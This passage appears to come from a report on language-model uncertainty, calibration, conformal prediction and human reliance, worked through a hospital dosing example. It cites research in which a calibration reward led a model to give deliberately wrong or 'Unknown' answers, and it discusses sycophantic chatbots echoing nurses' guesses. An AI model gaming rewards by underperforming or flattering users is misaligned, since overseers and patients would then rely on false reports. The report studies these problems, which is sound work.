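The table shows that a published figure for one model is a poor guide to another. The studies differ in their models, prompts and marking, so we cannot tell from the table which difference matters most. Changing the task can matter even more than changing the model. For Qwen3-1.7B, semantic entropy fell from 0.70 on trivia to 0.46 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, when the model had to answer without writing out its working. The 0.46 figure is imprecise because the model got very few of the problems right.

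### Models that reason at length

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which sometimes helps them judge their own work. In *ConfidenceBench*, GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.141 with little reasoning to 0.117 with the standard amount, then stayed about the same with more.

Reasoning can also make a model overconfident. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for their confidence before and after they solved each problem. The later estimates were often better, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's got worse on logic problems, where its calibration error rose from 34 to 47 points and its AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Confidence changed less on trivia questions.

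Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute when a model reasons at length, because each reply can run to thousands of tokens. Grünefeld and colleagues' classifier for reasoning traces needs only one trace. It uses 30 features of the trace, such as the average uncertainty early, midway and late, and how steadily uncertainty falls. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, it had an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for an earlier method based on the model's internal computations. Its gradient-based measures of epistemic uncertainty were slightly less informative than its features based on token probabilities. The method needs the model's weights, so it would not work through a commercial interface.

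### What a deployer can measure

A hospital that rents a chatbot usually sees only the text the chatbot produces. This rules out some, but not all, of the methods said to isolate epistemic uncertainty.

| Method | Access needed | Extra cost per answer | Claims to isolate epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | No |
| Stated confidence | Text | Little | No |
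| Agreement and semantic entropy | Text | About 5 to 10 replies | No |
| Comparison with other developers' models | Text from several models | Several replies | Yes |
| Ensembles and Bayesian adapters | Weights and training | High | Yes |
| Probes | Activations and marked answers | Almost none after training | No |
| Gradient method | Weights | One backward pass | Yes |

The methods marked "No" measure total uncertainty. If the chatbot's replies give different doses, its training data may have included little about the drug, or the nurse may have left out the patient's weight. Disagreement among one model's replies can therefore be epistemic, although Hamidieh and colleagues call it "aleatoric". For example, a model that guesses a different birthday each time does so because it lacks the fact.

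The methods marked "Yes" depend on assumptions about which models or weights are plausible. Comparing models from different developers is the only one that needs just the models' text output, and it could catch some of the chatbot's confident errors.

The hospital would have to test whichever score it chooses on its own marked doses. This takes more data than measuring the error rate, because the precision of a measured AUROC depends on the number of wrong answers. If the pharmacists checked 500 doses and found 10 wrong, a measured AUROC of 0.75 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.57 to 0.93. With the adult chatbot's 10,000 checked doses and 200 errors, the interval would narrow to about 0.71 to 0.79. The children's chatbot has only one known error, which is far too few to show whether any score works on that ward.

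## Turning confidence scores into decisions

A confidence score helps a deployer if it changes what the software does with an answer. The software can send the answer to the user, ask a question first, decline, or pass the case to a person. The best cut-off for choosing between these actions depends on how much harm errors do and how much effort checks take, but it works only if the score matches the model's accuracy. Deployers can correct a badly calibrated score using answers they have marked as right or wrong, and developers can train models to state more accurate scores. Neither method is yet enough for agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out a task over many steps.

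### The price of an error and the price of a check

The hospital can send a dose straight to the nurse or have a pharmacist check it first. Say a wrong dose costs \$500 on average in extra treatment and staff time, a check costs \$20, and the pharmacist catches every error. If a dose has probability $p$ of being right, sending it unchecked is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\times 500 < 20, \quad\text{which is the same as}\quad p > 1-\frac{20}{500} = 0.96.$$

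The hospital should therefore automate only above 96% confidence. At 99%, the expected cost of an error is \$5, so a check would waste \$15. At 90%, the expected cost is \$50, so skipping the check would waste \$30.

Chow published a general version of this rule in 1970, for programs that can either classify an input or reject it. The threshold depends on the two costs, not the model, so it can differ from drug to drug. If an error with one drug costs \$50,000, the threshold rises to 99.96%. The hospital would need about 7,500 consecutive doses without an error to be 95% confident that a group of answers was that reliable, so it may as well check every dose of that drug.

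Pharmacists miss errors too. If 1% of doses are still wrong after a check, the expected cost of a check rises from \$20 to \$25, and the threshold falls to 95%. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a method called learning to defer, which passes a case to a person when that person's expected loss, plus the cost of consulting them, is lower than the model's. If the pharmacist gets a drug wrong as often as the chatbot does, a check adds \$20 without reducing the error rate.

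All this assumes that doses with a score of 96% are right 96% of the time. If they are right only 85% of the time, each one that the hospital automates costs \$75 in expected errors, compared with \$20 for a check. An error rate of 15% is plausible, since Huang and colleagues' results imply that small post-trained models were wrong on 11% to 26% of the answers they gave at least 95% confidence.

A score that is too low does less damage. It sends good doses to the pharmacist, which can never waste more than \$20 each.

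### When a question is cheaper than a check

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that most deployed systems simply reject uncertain outputs, and they want systems to ask for clarification or look up information instead. Comparing expected costs shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose the chatbot is only 80% confident in a dose because the nurse left out the patient's weight. Sending the dose would cost \$100 in expected errors, and a check would cost \$20. Asking for the weight takes \$1 of the nurse's time. If the answer raises the confidence to 99%, expected errors fall to \$5, for a total of \$6.

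Now suppose the confidence is 80% because the training text hardly mentioned the drug. Asking for the weight would not help, so the hospital would pay \$1 for the question and then \$20 for the check. Searching the drug reference first would be better, but the hospital cannot tell from the score alone which of the two cases it faces.

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a rule from Deng and colleagues for choosing which question to ask. The software picks the question whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if the expected gain outweighs the burden of interrupting the user. The question with the most uncertain answer may not be the most useful one. For example, the chatbot may not know the patient's eye colour, but learning it would not change the dose.

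### Recalibrating on marked answers

Recalibration replaces a confidence score with the accuracy the deployer has observed at that score. Pharmacists check a sample of held-out doses, which were not used to build the system. If 200 of them score close to 96% and 170 of those are right, the software treats 96% as 85% from then on, and new doses with that score go to a pharmacist.

Accuracy in a narrow band is a noisy estimate when the band contains few answers, so statisticians usually fit a curve to all the answers. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers and can work with little data. Isotonic regression fits a staircase that can take any shape as long as it never goes down, which makes it more flexible, but it needs more answers. The hospital should then test the curve on another set of marked doses, because any curve looks better on the data used to fit it.

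Recalibrating with a rising curve keeps the doses in the same order, apart from ties, so it does not improve discrimination. If wrong doses score as high as right ones and 94% of all doses are right, an accurate curve would move every score to 94%, and the hospital would check every dose.

The hospital also needs enough data near the threshold. To be 95% confident that a band of scores is more than 96% accurate, it must check at least 74 doses from that band and find no errors. It should measure the curve again whenever the developer updates the model, since the existing curve describes only the previous version.

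### How many cases to automate

Selective prediction means answering only the cases that score above a threshold. A higher threshold makes the remaining answers more accurate but leaves more cases for people. Researchers plot this trade-off as a risk-coverage curve. The table shows the trade-off for 1,000 doses whose recalibrated scores are 99% (500 doses), 97% (200), 90% (200) and 70% (100).

| Doses automated | Accuracy of those doses | Cost of errors | Cost of checks | Total |
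|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | \$0 | \$20,000 | \$20,000 |
| 500 (score of 99%) | 99.0% | \$2,500 | \$10,000 | \$12,500 |
| 700 (97% or more) | 98.4% | \$5,500 | \$6,000 | \$11,500 |
| 900 (90% or more) | 96.6% | \$15,500 | \$2,000 | \$17,500 |
| All 1,000 | 93.9% | \$30,500 | \$0 | \$30,500 |

Automating 700 doses is cheapest, as the 96% rule predicts. Automating 900 costs \$6,000 more, even though their average accuracy of 96.6% is above the threshold, because the last 200 doses are only 90% accurate and cost \$50 each in expected errors. The threshold applies to each dose, not to the average across all automated doses.

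The curve also shows whether a plan is practical. If the pharmacists have time for only 100 checks per 1,000 doses, they can't carry out the cheapest option, so the hospital must hire staff, accept more errors or use the chatbot for fewer drugs.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, offers a mathematical guarantee about a list of possible answers rather than a single answer. For example, the model might assign a probability to each of an antibiotic's five standard doses, and the hospital might want the list to contain the right dose at least 90% of the time.

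1. It collects 99 past cases in which it knows the right dose. For each, it records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right dose, so a high number means that the model rated the right dose as unlikely.
2. It sorts the 99 numbers and takes the 90th smallest. Say this is 0.8.
3. For a new patient, it lists every dose for which 1 minus the probability is no more than 0.8. Those are the doses with a probability of at least 20%.

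With $n$ past cases and an acceptable miss rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the number in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, and the guarantee is

$$P(\text{the list contains the right answer}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The proof assumes only that the new case is "exchangeable" with the old ones, meaning that any ordering of the 100 cases was equally likely. The new case's number is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the right dose is on the list. The proof holds even if the model is inaccurate or poorly calibrated, but a poor model produces longer lists.

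List length can serve as a decision rule. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes KnowNo, a system in which a robot asks for help when its list of plausible plans is too long. The hospital could likewise automate the decision when a list contains a single dose and send longer lists to a pharmacist.

However, the 90% guarantee would not apply to the single-dose lists alone, because it is an average over all cases. If 600 of 1,000 lists contained one dose, and all 100 lists that missed the correct dose were among them, the automated doses would be right only 83% of the time.

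The average can also hide poor results for a group of patients. If nine in ten patients are adults, lists that contain the right dose for 95% of adults and 45% of children still reach 90% overall. The hospital could fix this by running the procedure separately on children's cases, if it had enough of them. The overall rate also varies with which past cases are sampled. With 99 past cases, the long-run rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points around 90%.

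If a new guideline halves the recommended dose, the old cases are no longer exchangeable with the new ones. The guarantee then no longer holds, and users cannot tell this from the lists. Free text is difficult for a different reason: there is no fixed set of answers to list. Software can sample several replies and apply the procedure to those, but the right answer may not be among them.

### Training a model to report its confidence

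Developers can also build calibration into the model. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which encourages guessing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and changed the reward to

$$R = c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% loses 0.81. If the true chance of being right is $p$, the expected reward is highest at $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. Honest confidence therefore earns the most for any given answer, and since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

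They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on HotpotQA questions, removing some of the passages needed to answer them so that the model would often lack information. They then tested it on those questions and on six other sets.

| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | Calibration error on HotpotQA | Calibration error on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 53 points | 40 points |
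| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 46 points |
| Ordinary reward plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 7 points | 24 points |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 3 points | 21 points |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the kind of question used in training, but lowered accuracy by about one point. When the model was trained on mathematics instead, its calibration error on mathematics fell from 26 to 10 points and its accuracy stayed level. The error on unfamiliar questions is still 21 points, far too large for a 96% threshold, so a hospital would still have to recalibrate on its own doses.

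The classifier, a second model trained to predict whether the first is right, did nearly as well on HotpotQA. On mathematics, it was better at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). The calibration reward's main advantage is that it needs only one model. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty hardly helped, leaving an error of 34 points on HotpotQA.

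Small changes to the reward can make a model much less accurate. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward with double the weight on the calibration term. The best expected reward for an answer with probability $p$ of being correct is then $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below 50%. A model can avoid the loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer, or replying "Unknown", with 0% confidence. On the hardest HotpotQA questions, a small model's accuracy fell from 21% to 10%. On a set of advanced mathematics problems, its accuracy fell to almost zero, even on the easy ones.

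Some of this would not matter to a hospital, because it would send any dose with less than 50% confidence to a pharmacist anyway, but giving up on easy problems would be a concern. Tan and colleagues proved which rewards avoid the problem. Among other conditions, the best expected reward must never fall as the chance of being right rises. Damani and colleagues' original formula meets this condition, and models trained with it stayed close to ordinary accuracy in most of the tests.

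Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, first put a confidence threshold in each training prompt and penalised wrong answers accordingly, using the same rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests. The threshold had little effect on the model's behaviour, and the model declined to answer too often even when the prompt allowed guessing. Averaging the penalty over all possible thresholds worked much better and gives the same formula as Damani and colleagues'. The model outputs its confidence, and separate software applies whatever threshold the deployer chooses.

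On 100 very hard mathematics problems, the 4-billion-parameter model ranked its right answers above its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for GPT-5, although GPT-5 solved more of the problems (68% against 40%). Some of this skill carried over to SimpleQA's factual questions, where the model's calibration error fell from 82 to 46 points, about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro but still much higher than Grok 4 (31) and GPT-5 (10). A small model can therefore learn to judge its mathematics well and still be an unreliable source of facts. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), also uses the confidence a model states during its reasoning.

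### Twenty steps instead of one answer

A hospital might use an agent to read a patient's record, look up a drug, calculate the dose and place the order. If this takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, the chance that all 20 are right is $0.98^{20}\approx 67\%$, assuming that errors are independent and the agent never corrects one. A confidence score for the final message may not reflect errors in earlier steps. For example, an agent that copied the wrong patient's weight at step 3 may do the arithmetic correctly at step 19 and report the dose with high confidence.

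Errors at different steps are rarely independent. In a 20-step task with an average accuracy of 98% per step, the success rate could be anywhere from 60%, if no run contains more than one error, to 98%, if the same 2% of runs contain all the errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* found that errors in simulated household tasks clustered in the same runs, so multiplying the steps' accuracies underestimated the success rate.

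Software that multiplies *stated* confidences can instead overestimate the chance of success if those confidences are too high. If an agent states 98% at every step but is right 95% of the time, the software calculates a 67% chance of finishing 20 independent steps without an error, when the true chance is 36%. On short chains of questions, this overconfidence outweighed the effect of clustering, so the product was too high.

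The study's most detailed experiment used Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. The agent had up to six steps to answer each of 300 HotpotQA questions by searching for articles, and it got 66% right. At every step it output a probability that its final answer would be right, which gave 954 estimates to compare with the results.

| Estimate of success | Calibration error, all steps together | Error at the worst of steps 1 to 4 | AUROC |
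|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated probability | 12.5 points | 28.9 points | 0.59 |
| The same, after isotonic recalibration | 2.8 points | 26.0 points | 0.59 |
| Product of the step confidences | 8.4 points | 16.7 points | 0.63 |
| Prediction from the step number alone | 4.6 points | 15.3 points | 0.56 |

The last row is a simple formula that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken. Its calibration error is lower than that of the raw stated probability, but the comparison is unfair because the researchers fitted the formula to the results of other runs. The AUROC comparison is fairer, and the agent's own estimate was only slightly better than the step count on that measure. Across the whole study, which covered four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat the step count.

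Recalibration looks excellent in the first column only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The agent's raw estimates were about 17 points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth. The worst-step figures leave out the fifth and sixth steps, which few runs reached. Only 15 runs reached the sixth step, and 13% of those succeeded. A hospital should therefore check calibration separately at different steps of a run, and treat a long run as a warning whatever confidence the agent states.

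Conformal guarantees also weaken over many steps. Each step depends on what the agent did before, which breaks exchangeability. Even if every step had a valid 99% guarantee, the risks could add up, so the guarantee for a 20-step run would be only 80%.

### Agents judging their own work

Programming tasks make it easy to check an agent's predictions, because tests show whether the code works. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave 100 difficult tasks from the SWE-bench Pro benchmark to agents built on three models, which newer ones have since replaced. A second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success before the work began, from the task and the existing code, and again afterwards, from the finished change. In a further version, the researchers prompted it to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

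| Model | Actual success | Estimate before | Estimate after | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Every estimate was much too high. The estimates made after the work barely separated working code from broken code, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58. The estimates made beforehand did slightly better for all three models, perhaps because a plausible-looking solution is reassuring, but 100 tasks are too few to confirm the difference.

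Kaddour and colleagues also collected estimates while the agents worked. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate was 58% a quarter of the way through a run and 17% at three quarters. Confidence fell about as much in successful runs as in failing ones, so the drop is not a useful warning of failure.

Looking for bugs made the estimates more accurate but roughly doubled the cost per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the search lowered estimates by about the same amount whether or not the code worked, so it added no information about which code worked. Platt scaling corrected that model's ordinary estimates far better, with a calibration error of 1 point compared with 30. For the other two models, estimates fell further on broken code, which suggests that the search found real faults, but the difference could be due to chance.

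Comparing predictions from different developers' models does not help when the models are all too optimistic about the same task. Here, all three models agreed in 87% of cases, before the work began, on whether the agent would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

### When to interrupt an agent

When a person should step in depends on the consequences of failure as well as its probability. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* adopts a proposal from Zhang and colleagues to compare the expected outcome if someone intervenes now with the expected outcome if the agent carries on. An email to the wrong person is harder to undo than opening the wrong file. If a failed search in the drug reference costs the hospital \$2 to repeat, a \$20 check isn't worthwhile, however unsure the agent is. The 96% threshold applies again before the agent places an order. The timing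 of a warning matters as much as the threshold, because a warning is of little use once the patient has taken the drug.

An agent may also need to stop because the request is unclear. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) prompted agents at each step to score both their confidence in the next action and their uncertainty about the request. Low confidence alone could mean either a hard task or a vague request. The uncertainty score ranged from 0 if the request allowed only one interpretation to 1 if critical details were missing, and agents had to ask for clarification when it was 0.5 or higher.

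Matsnev tested this on five models, using online shopping and simulated household tasks. About half the requests were missing details, such as a product's colour, that had been deliberately removed. If an agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and continued. The comparison method used a single confidence number and let the agent decide whether to ask.

| Average over five models | Single number | Two numbers | Asking every time |
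|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks: F1 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Household tasks: correct decisions | 58% | 68% | 50% |
| Shopping: F1 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Shopping: correct decisions | 32% | 49% | 50% |

F1 combines the share of vague requests that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were justified. The new method improved F1 greatly, by 73% on the household tasks. But F1 is a generous measure. Because half the requests were vague, an agent that asked every time would have matched the new method on household tasks and beaten it on shopping, as the last column shows. The share of correct decisions is a clearer measure, and it shows a real gain on household tasks but results no better than chance on shopping.

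The averages also combine models that behaved very differently. On the shopping tasks, GLM-4.7 asked for clarification on about 83% of the vague requests, while GPT-5.1 did so on only about 11% and was usually wrong to ask when it did. The agents were overconfident in their actions throughout.

The extra instructions lowered average task success across all the tests from 28.6% to 27.0%, and GPT-5.1's success on simulated websites from 32% to 19%. Matsnev attributes this to agents reasoning about whether the request was clear instead of about the task, and expects training to work better than prompting. In one study Matsnev cites, training raised a small model's accuracy at clarifying requests from 36.5% to 65.2%. For the hospital's agent, a form that requires the patient's weight would be more reliable than either method, but it covers only the missing details that someone thought of in advance.

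## Whether people's trust follows the model's reliability

A confidence score protects a patient only if someone sees it and acts on it correctly. In experiments, people judge a chatbot's answers partly by their wording and length, and they are much worse than the model's own probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. Telling users that the model is uncertain can make them accept fewer wrong answers, but sometimes they accept fewer right ones too. This matters for safety because organisations and the EU's AI Act rely on human overseers to catch a model's errors.

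### Four possible outcomes

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is a behaviour, such as giving the dose that a chatbot recommends. A nurse may distrust the chatbot but follow it because the ward is busy, or trust it and still look up every dose. Conversation logs are not enough to tell these cases apart. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they record what users type next but omit most of their beliefs and later decisions.

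Reliance is appropriate when people accept right advice and reject wrong advice:

| | Nurse accepts the advice | Nurse rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

The accuracy of final decisions cannot show how well people judge when to trust a chatbot. If the chatbot is right 98% of the time, a nurse who accepts all its answers will also be right 98% of the time but will never catch an error. Researchers therefore often ask people to answer a question alone, then show them the advice and let them change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used a sequence like this.

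Two common measures count only the cases in which the first answer differed from the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines them as

$$\text{RAIR}=\frac{\text{right advice accepted}}{\text{right advice accepted}+\text{right advice rejected}},\qquad \text{RSR}=\frac{\text{wrong advice rejected}}{\text{wrong advice rejected}+\text{wrong advice accepted}}.$$

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) combines two rates, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR), into the ratio RAIR/(1 − RSR). A ratio of 1 means that people accept advice equally often whether it is right or wrong.

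Suppose nurses and the chatbot disagree about 100 doses, of which the chatbot has 60 right and the nurses have 40 right. The hospital tries three displays:

| | No warning | Same warning on every dose | Informative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 48 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 16 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| RAIR | 80% | 60% | 90% |
| RSR | 40% | 60% | 70% |
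| Ratio | 1.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Right final doses | 64 | 60 | 82 |

The blanket warning cuts over-reliance by a third, from 24 cases to 16, and improves the ratio. But patients receive four more wrong doses, because the nurses also reject more of the good advice. A hospital that measured only over-reliance, or only the ratio, would wrongly conclude that the warning had helped.

### What people infer from an answer

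Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of a model's uncertainty is conveyed to its users. Their 301 participants each read answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. Participants saw the model's explanation but not its internal probability.

The internal probabilities of GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o ranked right answers above wrong ones 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations did so 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants also tended to overestimate the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

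Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them judge whether answers were correct. The median length of GPT-3.5's explanations was 115 words for long ones and 34 for short ones. Across the models, participants' AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." The confident tone of ordinary answers probably adds to the problem, since users take a plain statement as a confident one, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025).

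Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal probability. They had collected ratings of answers that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and they kept only those where the phrase matched the probability. In these cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, but their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve.

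The participants didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they followed the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. Learning that a dose is doubtful helps a nurse only if they can ask a pharmacist or check a drug reference. The participants could do neither, so the experiments may understate the value of honest wording in a hospital.

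### When saying "I'm not sure" helps

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, an early experiment by Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), 404 participants answered eight difficult yes/no medical questions and were allowed to look things up. Some had no AI help. The rest saw answers from a fictional search engine that was wrong on half the questions. For two of these groups, half the answers began with an expression of doubt, using first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" in one group and impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" in the other.

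| Group | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% |

People's overall accuracy rose from 63.9% to 72.8% when the AI expressed doubt in the first person. The gain from impersonal doubt was smaller and not statistically significant. Even with first-person doubt, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people who had no AI, probably because they relied on its answer instead of doing their own research. People without the AI searched the internet for 93% of their answers, compared with 19% for people who saw the AI express no doubt.

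The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedging still helped overall because the AI was wrong so often. In the first-person group, a hedge raised participants' accuracy by about 8 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 or 4 when the AI was right. If those effects held elsewhere, random hedging would improve overall accuracy only for a system that was wrong more than about 30% of the time. If a chatbot with a 2% error rate gave 1,000 doses and hedged them all, users would reach the correct answer on about 2 more of the 20 wrong doses and roughly 30 fewer of the 980 right ones.

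The model therefore has to hedge mainly on its wrong answers, which is difficult if the hedging depends on its own stated confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that current models are especially overconfident on hard tasks, so they would hedge too little where nurses most need a warning.

Frequent hedging can also make people less willing to use a system, which would be a loss if the system is reliable. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, first-person expressions of doubt lowered people's wish to use the search engine from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, but hardly changed how trustworthy they thought it was.

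Small differences in wording may affect how much people rely on an answer. In a trivia task described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it came with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% with "I'm pretty certain it's". All the percentages are multiples of 4, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so the gap between "sure" and "certain" could be partly noise, but the gap between "not sure" and the two confident phrases is far too large to be noise.

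### Scores, highlights and disclaimers

People may not use an uncertainty score even when they are shown one. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw a score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on words the model had given a low probability.

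| Display | Agreed with the AI | Own answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 65.7% | 61.7% |
| Score for each step | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. The score for the whole answer made people less confident in their own answers but did not measurably change how often they followed the AI. Highlighting made them follow it more, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked words were safe.

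The scores for each step discouraged checking. People who saw them clicked on a source for about 32% of questions, against 56% with no scores, and searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere, but the scores did not improve their judgement. The researchers deliberately used ordinary scores, which are often overconfident, so the experiment is a fair test of what a hospital might install today but reveals little about what an accurate score could do.

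Bo and colleagues had 400 people answer questions from the US law school admission test and estimate how many beans were in a jar, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. They compared ordinary advice with three alternatives: highlighting uncertain words, leaving the reader to work out the final answer from the advice, and adding a fixed reminder to verify the information. The alternatives tended to reduce reliance on good and bad advice alike. Only the reminder improved the ratio of appropriate reliance, and only on the admission test questions.

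On those questions, participants were right 36% of the time alone and 46% with advice. They would have been right 62% of the time if they had always picked the correct answer when either they or the advice had it. In some conditions, their confidence also rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice, so a nurse's confidence would be a poor guide to which doses need rechecking.

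The reminder was the same on every question, so it can't have indicated which answers were wrong. It probably worked by prompting people to think again. Bo and colleagues warn that users may learn to ignore such a message, but their experiment took about ten minutes, much too short to test this.

Links to sources may do more than explanations to keep people from trusting wrong answers. *PaperTrail* (2026) cites a study in which explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while verifiable sources reduced over-reliance on wrong ones. But links only help people check an answer if they open them. *Epistemic Alignment* (Clark, Shen and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that citations increased trust even when they were random.

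Results from other studies are mixed. Raees and Papangelis classify one study, which showed people the AI's uncertainty, as having no effect on appropriate reliance. They report better results for second opinions and for methods that make people think before accepting advice. They also found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, so this research is better evidence about patients who consult a chatbot than about pharmacists.

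### When the chatbot agrees

RAIR and RSR exclude every case where the person and the AI initially gave the same answer, even if both were wrong. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, makes such cases more common. If a nurse types "It's 500 mg twice a day, isn't it?" and the chatbot says yes, the nurse may treat this as a second opinion even though the chatbot only repeated the nurse's answer.

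*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically how this can mislead even a rational user. Each example an AI picks to fit the user's hypothesis seems to confirm it, so the user becomes more certain without getting closer to the truth. In an accompanying experiment, people tried to discover a rule about numbers. Random sequences included examples that fitted the true rule but contradicted people's guesses, whereas the sycophantic AI never provided such examples.

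User ratings would not reveal a chatbot's sycophancy. In two experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. Those experiments concerned social judgements, which often have no single right answer, but a hospital that chose between chatbots on nurses' satisfaction could likewise favour the more sycophantic one. Asking nurses to enter the patient's details without proposing a dose would at least stop the chatbot from echoing their answer.

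### Measures a risk manager could use

| Measure | What the hospital would learn | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Trust questionnaire | Whether nurses like the chatbot and want to use it | Whether they follow it at the right times |
| Override rate | How often nurses reject its doses | Whether the rejected doses were wrong |
| RAIR and RSR | Whether nurses choose well when they disagree with it | Mistakes that the nurse and chatbot share |
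| Accuracy with and without the chatbot | Whether nurses do better with it | Why they do better or worse |
| Override rate over time | Whether reliance is changing | Whether the change is justified |

The last row matters because nurses will use the chatbot for months, and a run of good answers may make them less careful. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (Economides, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) argues for evaluating the interaction between person and AI, including how trust changes with repeated use. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in AI* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes interfaces that show uncertainty and conflicts and keep a record of the reasoning. Both papers are conceptual and offer no data on whether their proposals work.

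In *Trust as a Trajectory Property*, Yu (2026) treats trust as a property of a sequence of interactions. Yu tracks eight quantities, including confidence, trust, verification effort and cost, and identifies a "stability zone" in which they stay within acceptable limits. In 3,000 predictions of whether intensive care patients would die, trust was 85.6% inside the zone and 55.4% outside it.

That is a large difference, but "trust" here means that clinicians did not override the prediction, which is usually called reliance. The data come from MIMIC-IV, an archive of past hospital stays, so the overrides were presumably inferred from the records rather than observed as clinicians read the model's output. Yu's experiments on groups of AI judges are partly simulated. A hospital could borrow the idea of watching for changes over time, but it would still need to check the doses themselves, because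 a falling override rate could mean either that the chatbot has improved or that the nurses have stopped checking its output.

### Human oversight and the errors nobody flags

Human oversight is one of the AI Act's main safeguards for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must make it possible for overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

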